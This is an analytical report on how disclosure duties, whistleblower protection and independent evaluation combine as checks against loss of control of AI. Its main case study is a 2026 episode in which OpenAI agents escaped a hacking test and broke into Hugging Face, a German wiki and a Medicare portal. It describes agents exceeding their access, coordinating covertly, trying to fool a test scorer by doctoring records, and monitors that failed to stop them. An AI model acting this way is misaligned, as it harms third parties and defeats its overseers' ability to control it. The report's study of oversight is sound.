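# Disclosure rules, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation as joint safeguards against loss of control of advanced AI

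## Loss of control, three checks on developers, and how the checks combine

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models, monitor them in use and decide how to respond to what they find. Outsiders, including governments, depend on these companies for most of what they learn about the dangers. Three kinds of check could give outsiders more information. Disclosure rules require developers to report risks and incidents. Whistleblower protection shields employees who warn of danger. Independent evaluation lets experts whom the developer does not control examine its models or safeguards.

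Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot promptly notice, stop or correct it. The danger is real, since in July 2026 OpenAI's own models got out of a test environment and broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

### What counts as loss of control

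Many published definitions are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, reserves the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is looser. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it attributes the risk to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include a temporary loss.

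*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no agreed meaning of "loss of control", either in writing on AI or in older industries. In aviation the phrase can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path; in the nuclear sector it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a lost radioactive source. The playbook therefore plots twelve scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and divides the result into three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the standard case.

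By the definition above, an episode can count as loss of control even if it lasts a weekend and does modest damage, provided the developer failed to notice or stop it promptly. The drawback of this low bar, which Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf", is that a deviation is poor evidence that a catastrophe is near. But the low bar suits the study of oversight, because small episodes leave records that people can learn from. The definition also takes the developer's point of view. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does too, describing control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The definition above mostly leaves aside the "passive" form, in which people hand decisions to AI systems bit by bit until nobody can follow them. In that case, there may be no incident to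 report and no single developer to report it.

Experts disagree widely about how likely severe forms of loss of control are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some who doubt the risk think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The second argument depends on the monitoring working, so somebody has to check that it does.

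Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies on eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and called the overall evidence "weakly plausible". They were grading the quality and direction of the evidence, not estimating a probability. The evidence covers only systems available by mid-2025, a year before the July 2026 attack. Their most useful finding is that the grade is so low because no study scored well on external validity, meaning that nobody could be confident that behaviour in a staged experiment carries over to real work. Records of how models behave in real work would be the obvious remedy, but the developers hold most of them.

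### Why the developer sees the signs first

After a model is trained and tested, it often goes through a period of internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use it before any public release. Odd behaviour can appear at each of these stages, and outsiders are usually present at none of them. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that a public release produces information outside the company's control, because users complain, researchers test the model, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. During internal deployment, outsiders learn only what the company lets out. The result, they write, is that "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". Nuclear regulation avoids this problem by putting inspectors on site, and drug regulation avoids it by requiring companies to submit trial protocols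 before the trial begins.

The internal stage can also be the riskier one. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run versions of their models that comply with any request, because researchers find them more useful. Such models may be able to edit the company's code or launch training runs, which customers' chatbots cannot do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which describes this point as speculative, adds that developers who do not test a model systematically before using it internally may discover what it can do during that use.

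Something close to that happened in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave a limited group of staff a model built to work alone for very long periods, saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, and paused access. It then wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored access. It is fairly encouraging that the company caught the problem itself. But it published its account several weeks after restoring access, so outsiders who might have disagreed with that decision learned of it only after it had taken effect.

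The best public catalogue of such behaviour has the same dependence on developers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, took 21 of the cases from documents that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies passed on two more anonymously, and METR found the other 18 in its own tests of models that developers had shared with it. All 44 therefore came to light because a developer either disclosed them or gave METR access to its models. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. It also found that none of the agents had effectively disabled monitors or erased logs, so routine monitoring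 could have caught every case. That is reassuring about the 44 cases, but a list of detected cases would look much the same whether or not worse ones had gone undetected.

### Three checks and their blind spots

Technical oversight, the testing and monitoring of AI models by the developer or outside evaluators, produces most of the knowledge about how models behave. The three checks are meant to get that knowledge, or comparable findings from outsiders, to people who can act on it.

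| Check | What it can bring to light | Who has to act | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | What the developer already knows, and chooses or has to tell | A regulator or legislature; customers and the press, by applying pressure | Problems the developer missed, left out or could lawfully keep to itself |
| Employee reporting | Decisions inside the company, such as a shortened test or an overruled warning | Managers and the board; a regulator or the public if they do nothing | Whatever staff are afraid to report, or never see from their own desks |
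| Independent evaluation | Weaknesses in models and safeguards, including some the developer overlooked | The developer; a regulator, if it has the power to insist | Anything outside the access the evaluators got, and anything that changed afterwards |

A disclosure rule requires developers to publish information on risks, safeguards or incidents, or to give it to a government. It can cover a safety framework, which is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, or a risk report, which is its published argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its current models are. It can also cover critical safety incidents, which are events that a law such as California's SB 53 requires developers to report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers also report near misses, upcoming training runs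 and failures of their internal procedures.

All of this depends on what the developer knows and is willing or obliged to disclose. In September 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents had taken over the site, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI replied that there is no clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people intended) found in training, evaluation and deployment. That reply has some merit, but a company can disclose that its software has taken over someone else's website without such a standard.

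Employees can know things that disclosure forms don't cover, such as whether a deadline cut a test short, whether a manager dismissed a warning, and whether a published claim matches what happened. Employee reporting means warning managers, the board, a regulator or the public about such problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor, credits whistleblowers with helping to uncover misconduct and identify systemic risks.

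The weakness of relying on whistleblowers is that speaking up can damage their careers. Whistleblower protection law forbids punishing someone for a protected report and provides a remedy if it happens, but the remedy can be weak. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that some American statutes offer only a right to sue after retaliation, while others add a financial reward. A right to sue is useful, but it helps only after the damage to a career has begun. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that protecting contractors and third parties as well may strengthen accountability, but would require additional reporting channels and legal mechanisms.

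Independent evaluation means testing, audit or investigation of a developer's models or safeguards by a body the developer does not control. It can find problems the developer missed. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Anthropic and OpenAI let government testers in Britain and the United States attack non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen them.

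What evaluators can find depends on the access they are given. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the agents working inside their companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how staff used them. METR judged it plausible that these agents were both able and inclined to set up a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps working by itself without any human knowing. Public documents would probably not have been enough to reach that conclusion.

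Access on those terms is unusual. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe custom contracts that let developers heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, evaluators rely on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place current practice at the lowest level at best, and consider the two highest not yet feasible. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing.

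### Layered defence and the arithmetic of overlap

If each check misses a good deal, it is natural to use all of them. Engineers call this general approach defence in depth, and the standard picture of it is the "Swiss cheese" model of the psychologist James Reason. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes how the model applies to medicine. Each barrier against an accident is a slice of cheese with holes that open and close at random, and the hazard reaches the patient only when the holes in every slice line up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes its own Swiss cheese diagram and compares AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which works perfectly alone.

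The appeal of the idea is mathematical. If barriers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances:

P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit of combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance of total failure is still one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

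The three checks on developers are nowhere near that reliable, so take some humbler numbers. They are invented for illustration, as nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that disclosure catches 50 per cent of serious problems, employee reporting 30 per cent and independent evaluation 40 per cent. The checks then miss 50, 70 and 60 per cent respectively. If they fail independently, the share of problems that gets past all three is:

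0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.21, or 21 per cent

Suppose that 30 out of 100 problems are invisible to all three checks, but each check still catches the same share of the 100 as before.

- The checks can never find 30 of them, which leaves 70 that they might find.
- Disclosure still catches 50, all of them now among the 70. It misses 20 of the 70, or 28.6 per cent.
- Employee reporting catches 30 of the 70 and misses 40, or 57.1 per cent.
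- Independent evaluation catches 40 of the 70 and misses 30, or 42.9 per cent.
- If the checks are independent within the 70, the share of those that all three miss is 0.286 × 0.571 × 0.429 = 0.07, which comes to about 5 problems.
- Adding back the 30 invisible ones gives about 35 missed problems out of 100.

The number of missed problems rises from 21 to 35 although no single check has got worse. Someone who audited the checks one at a time would measure 50, 30 and 40 per cent in both cases and could not tell them apart. Better checks of the same kind would not help much, since even perfect detection among the visible problems would leave 30 undetected. The overlap between checks can matter more than their catch rates. With these same rates, the three checks could together miss as many as 50 problems if employees and evaluators only find what disclosure has already revealed, or none if each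 finds what the others overlook.

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several safeguards at once, and these three checks could all fail this way. If an agent's actions leave no trace in the logs, the developer has nothing to disclose, employees have nothing to report and evaluators have nothing to read. The effect would be similar if managers let very few people use a new model. A model that behaves well whenever it is tested could also have a similar effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests, which could mislead both the developer's testers and outside evaluators.

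This problem also arises in particle physics. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, redundant barriers are not necessarily independent, because the failure of one may make the failure of another more likely. Variety helps, since a detector's safety system can pick up a cooling failure through flow, pressure or temperature, and a fault in one kind of sensor need not affect the others. But variety does not guarantee independence, as the same work points out.

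There is some evidence on how far different AI models fall short of independence, which matters when they are used as safeguards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study in which twelve different models wrote programs for 224 problems. The programs failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent programs. Writing code is a different task from watching for misbehaviour, so the figure does not carry over directly. Still, a developer that uses one AI model to monitor another should not assume that the two will fail independently.

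### From noticing to stopping

In the Swiss cheese model, the checks work in parallel, so each has its own chance to catch the problem and one success is enough. But much of real oversight works in sequence. Somebody has to notice the problem, the news has to reach a person with authority, and that person has to understand it and act in time. If any step fails, the whole process fails. Parallel checks make overall failure less likely because their chances of failure multiply, but in a sequence the chances of success multiply, so each added step makes success less likely.

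Carry on with the invented numbers. Three independent checks that together miss 21 per cent of problems catch 79 per cent. Say that 60 per cent of those warnings reach someone with the power to intervene, and that this person acts in time on half of them:

0.79 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.237

Although 79 per cent of the problems are detected, fewer than a quarter are stopped. Raising detection to 100 per cent would increase the share stopped to only 30 per cent, while keeping detection at 79 per cent and raising the rate of timely action from 50 to 80 per cent would increase it to 38 per cent. OpenAI did have warnings in July 2026, as the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) indicates.

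Engineers who study control systems have a list of the ways control can fail, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to AI. A controller may have correct information and still make an unsafe decision. The information may be wrong, corrupted or late. The decision may be right but not carried out, or it may be carried out without the system responding as expected. Disclosure, employee reporting and evaluation mainly address bad information. They can also put some pressure on a manager who has the facts and goes ahead anyway, but they offer very little protection against a model that keeps running after it is ordered to stop.

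The effect of a warning therefore depends on who receives it. Managers inside the company can pause a model the same day, but they also have the most to lose from a delay. An outside evaluator can usually publish and persuade, but cannot shut a model down. Kolt and colleagues list what a government body would need to make much use of reports: secure handling of sensitive information, the technical competence to understand it, the legal authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. They call this combination a new "muscle" for governments, one that will take time and talent to build. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that different developers' models may share a vulnerability, so an outside assessment has to reach everyone who may need to act on it, which requires a channel set up in advance.

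### Complements, substitutes and deterrence

Two checks are complements if each is more useful when the other is present, and substitutes if each is less useful. The clearest complements are steps that must all work, such as noticing trouble with a model and having the power to halt it, because each is useless without the other.

Parallel checks are substitutes by default, even when they are fully independent. Suppose evaluators working alone would catch 40 problems in 100. If employees already catch 30, evaluators add only 28 (0.4 × 70), because employees have already caught the other 12. Together they catch 58, which is better than 40, but a case for using all three checks does not show that they are complements.

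Parallel checks become complements only if one makes the other much more effective. In this example, the evaluators' catch rate would have to rise from 40 to above 57 per cent (40 ÷ 70) before their work added more alongside employee reports than without them. A good tip might raise the rate that far. An engineer who tells an auditor which log to open can save weeks of searching, and Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews in the access that auditors should have. Disclosure can also help evaluators. Charnock and colleagues argue that it creates a record against which outsiders can test later claims, and that auditors who do not know about a major internal deployment may misjudge a developer's risks altogether.

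One check can also weaken another. A regulator that has received a polished risk report may see less need to pay for an audit, and a board that has hired evaluators may decide that an engineer's concerns are already being dealt with. In such cases, adding a check could even reduce the total protection.

The arithmetic so far treats the number of problems as fixed, but deterrence can reduce it. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 study which found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Kolt and colleagues hope that compulsory reporting of test results would discourage developers from racing ahead at the expense of safety. If deterrence cut 100 problems to 80, three independent checks that together miss 21 per cent would let through 17 problems instead of 21, even though they would catch the same share.

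Deterrence makes checks hard to judge by their results. An audit may find nothing because it deterred bad behaviour or because it is useless. Deterrence affects a model's odd behaviour only through the care that people take in training, testing and confining the model. It should therefore work better against skipped tests than against failures that nobody foresaw. If a badly designed duty requires a company to report whatever it finds, the company has a reason to look less hard for problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the new transparency laws as too recent for a detailed assessment of their effects on AI developers' risk management or on actual outcomes.

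### Are the holes really random?

Safety researchers have criticised the Swiss cheese model for years, mainly for treating the alignment of holes as random. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, counts it among the older models that safety science has moved beyond. In its account, risk depends on how a system fits together, and the most important defences take that structure into account. A company in a hurry will shorten its tests, thin out its reports and lose patience with worried staff at the same time. The Swiss cheese model leaves out this shared cause because it shows each defence as a separate slice.

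The drawing can also create false confidence. An official who sees three safeguards on a slide may multiply their failure rates, formally or by instinct, and get a combined rate of about 21 per cent when the true rate is 35. Worse, the official may then permit something riskier because of the lower figure.

In the hospitals Reason described, the holes in successive safeguards mostly lined up by chance. An AI system that keeps trying can, given enough attempts, find a way through them. OpenAI reports that its long-running model kept trying when it met a barrier, and warns that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them.

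Dung and Mai recommend keeping several layers of safeguards without assuming that they fail independently. They would first ask which failures the safeguards share, and would give priority to a safeguard that fails in different conditions from the rest, often even over a more reliable one that fails along with them. Their analysis is theoretical and concerns methods of training AI models, so it does not show how much disclosure, employee reporting and independent evaluation overlap. But the reasoning also applies to these checks, and their answer seems right as far as it goes. The three checks do differ in some ways, since a compliance department, an engineer and an outside tester have different information and different reasons to keep quiet. However, all three depend on what the developer's own systems record.

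In the invented case where 35 problems in 100 get through, 30 of them are invisible to every check. Improving the evaluators so that they catch 50 per cent of all problems instead of 40, still only among the visible ones, reduces the 35 to about 33. Adding a new check that finds just one in five of the invisible problems, and no others, reduces it to 29. Judged alone, the new check would look like a waste of money because it catches only 6 problems in 100.

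## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: who noticed and who was told

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI thought they were isolated in a test environment. Both companies later published dated accounts, from which readers can work out, almost day by day, who noticed what and whom they told.

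### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the filters that normally keep its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with safeguards switched on, played a smaller part.

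Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on such tasks left notes for one another on an internal server, and some found a way to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they used login credentials they had found in public to get into Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

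OpenAI believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that examined the agents' transcripts, disagree. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On either reading, nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack another company.

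### The timeline

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed or learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first note to other agents on an internal server | No alert on record |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team sees some of this at around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Agents take administrator control of the server | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert; staff let the test continue |
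| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy traffic knocks the server out | A second alert; OpenAI takes the server offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | No alert on record |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the attack and cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, though nobody yet knows whose agents they were |
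| 19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI realises that its models attacked Hugging Face, and tells the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI issues its first statement | The public |
| Late July | OpenAI adds updates; Hugging Face publishes a technical reconstruction | The public |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff describe the message board at Black Hat, a security conference | The public |
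| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | The public |

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out suspicious patterns in security data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company tried to analyse the attackers' logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a freely downloadable model on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

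It is slightly unclear exactly when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. On Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had done so "earlier this week", which points to Monday the 13th, the day it ended the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to the weekend. In both accounts, Hugging Face detected the intrusion at least six days before OpenAI's alert of 19 July.

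Hugging Face had also contacted law enforcement by 16 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI understood its own role. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* gives the same order of events, citing people familiar with the investigation.

After reading the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attackers had accessed its data. Two days later, an alert showed that agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating this, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation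 had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, which confirmed the link to OpenAI.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found out, and the public a day later. Its first statement was less forthcoming about how it had found out. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own side. Both claims are true, but a reader would hardly have guessed that OpenAI's discovery came six days after the attack had ended, or that its staff had been dealing with the same kind of behaviour since May.

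### The warnings before the attack

Hugging Face was the first to detect the attack, but OpenAI had received warnings well before it. Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The responders correctly traced this to ExploitGym and understood that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had administrator control of the server. This time they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had regained internet access through a different vulnerability.

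The first warning therefore came from technical oversight inside the developer. Disclosure rules, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation had contributed nothing by then. OpenAI noticed signs of trouble several times but had difficulty with the later steps needed to stop it. It concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the server software, about the weakness that OpenAI's agents had exploited. This disclosure was prompt and proper, and it let JFrog work on a repair. But JFrog couldn't stop the agents from looking for another weakness, and the people who could stop them restarted the tests a day later.

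OpenAI's report does not describe what the team that saw the behaviour in May did next. It acknowledges that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of the message board and its significance, although the responders of 27 June knew about the board. The report gives no sign that any employee suffered for raising the alarm. The information seems to have stayed with people who treated each episode as a technical fault, and legal protection against retaliation does little to prevent that.

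The public has only OpenAI's account of what happened before July. METR and Redwood Research concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

### Why OpenAI's monitoring failed

Of OpenAI's explanations in the report, the most important is that it monitored research tests such as ExploitGym much less than the models its employees used for coding. OpenAI had long monitored its models' "chain of thought", the running text in which a model works through a problem, for signs of misbehaviour. The test also ran without "auto-review", a system OpenAI offers customers in which a second model vets risky actions. OpenAI later tried auto-review on transcripts from the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

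Responsibility was also unclear. Misbehaving agents did not fit neatly into OpenAI's categories of safety incident and security incident, and several specialist teams were needed to deal with them. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt every test of a given type at once, which suggests that responders lacked a quick way to do so in July. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no use of those credentials against the tool, but an agent that could switch off the monitor would be a clear case of common-cause failure.

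Agents tried hard to fool the scorer by doctoring the records of their own actions. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its monitors use, so the evidence was still available to anyone who checked.

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring works, because OpenAI expanded the system after the attack and knew what to look for. Staff would also have had to respond to the alert better than they did to the one on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, which looks like a real improvement. Under that rule, staff should have stopped the test in June, since the responders had confirmed that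 the alert was genuine.

Forlini notes that the report leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents, any code, and the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. OpenAI did not answer a question about the missing prompt. Hugging Face's reconstruction does include code. The report quotes a one-line note from May in which an agent asks for a missing file, but its fuller example of a message is made up. There is a case for leaving out code, because it might help other attackers. The case for withholding the prompt is harder to see, because outsiders need it to judge how far the agents strayed from their instructions.

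### The incidents that came out later

OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and testing in response to the attack. In an update on 28 July, it mentioned a few other cases in which models had used exposed credentials and said it had found nothing else as severe. Much more emerged over the next three months.

The first case concerned DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site. They used it as another message board to exchange ways of cheating on tasks and hiding what they were doing. The activity began in May. When the moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backups. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the edits in late August while searching the internet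 for traces of unauthorised agents, and Reuters published the story on 4 September.

*OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the activity as undetected until late August. That description is too kind to OpenAI, because the moderator had evidently noticed something in June, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The researchers also found that OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode.

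The Medicare case took longer and involved a government. On 18 June an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and the government told the public on 24 September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent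 reached patients' records.

The following day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and data from the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents read only public information there. On the same day Transluce, an independent research lab, announced that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce had been following traces on the open web and had passed some of its findings to OpenAI. It also found suspicious activity on other federal and state websites, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI.

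Meanwhile, OpenAI had started to publish cases of AI misbehavior in batches. The first six appeared on 16 September and included attempts to conceal mistakes and fabricate data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI also promised to disclose such incidents more systematically and announced a new process for reporting safety issues internally, which Fried and Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. On 16 October, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had published another four. OpenAI rated two of these "critical", and it discovered and disclosed both only months after they happened.

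| Incident | Began | OpenAI knew | Became public | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, after 9 days | 16 July, after 5 days | Hugging Face; OpenAI then identified its own models |
| German wiki | May | Some weeks before 4 September | 4 September, after three to four months | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August, after 55 days | 24 September, after 98 days | OpenAI told the agency after 84 days; the government told the public |
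| US government websites | Unclear | Unclear | 25 September | OpenAI; Transluce for the Education Department |
| Two "critical" cases | Months earlier | Months after the event | 16 October | OpenAI |

### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI has given a different reason for each delay. It said that it had wanted to finish investigating the Medicare incident before giving the Australian agencies a full account, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings faster. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post that draws on the company's own account, reports both statements. A spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam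 Altman, conceded more generally that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked". He also said in October that further disclosures would follow, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

Critics see a pattern of OpenAI disclosing incidents only when it can no longer avoid doing so. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article, argues that a company under voluntary rules shares what it wants and hides the rest. Koch and two co-authors, some of whom help AI whistleblowers, wrote it after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The article points out that OpenAI spoke about the Hugging Face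 attack only after the victim had, and about the wiki only after outsiders had found it. It adds that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when asked.

The critics are a little unfair to OpenAI over Hugging Face, because it could not have disclosed what it did not know, and it went public within a day of finding out. Their criticism over Medicare is stronger. OpenAI had warned JFrog about a weakness within about a day of discovering the compromised server, and on 21 July it published findings it called preliminary so that others could defend themselves. It clearly knew how to send an early warning, yet Services Australia did not hear about a hole in a public-facing server for 29 days.

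OpenAI's argument about the wiki explains why one report left out the case, but not why the company published nothing else about it, even though the 28 July update had already mentioned activity from unrelated tests. Reuters' sources offered a different explanation, that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged the investigation, and nobody has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

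### Would a duty to disclose have helped?

The time it takes for a victim to hear from a developer has two parts, the time until the developer notices and the time until it tells. A disclosure duty that starts on discovery can shorten only the second. Suppose the law had required OpenAI to notify anyone affected within three days of discovering an incident. (Whether California's SB 53 required any report is a separate question, which turns on the law's threshold.)

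- Hugging Face: 9 days to notice and none to tell. The duty changes nothing.
- Medicare: 55 days to notice and 29 to tell, 84 in all. The duty cuts this to 58.

Saving twenty-six days would have been useful, and a rule that named a proper recipient might have saved several more by keeping the warning out of a general inbox. But about two thirds of the Medicare delay would have remained. Such a duty would probably have made the most difference in the case of the wiki, if Reuters' sources are right that OpenAI already knew.

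A duty to report near misses, which Kolt and colleagues have proposed, would have required an earlier report. The agents' seizure of an internal server would probably count as a near miss. With the same three-day limit, a report on the discovery of 5 July would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A regulator would have been very unlikely to read the report, understand it and intervene in that time. The duty is more likely to have helped inside the company, where whoever wrote the report might have compared the observations of May and June with those of July and asked whether the tests should restart. This is a guess, but it fits OpenAI's admission that the relevant leaders had not seen the whole picture.

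The longest delays occurred because no one had searched the records. OpenAI had held the records of the Medicare breach since June, but found them only when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review what it described as billions of training and testing runs. A disclosure duty that begins on discovery does not require a company to search. A requirement to monitor internal tests, or to review past runs after a serious incident, would address these delays more directly.

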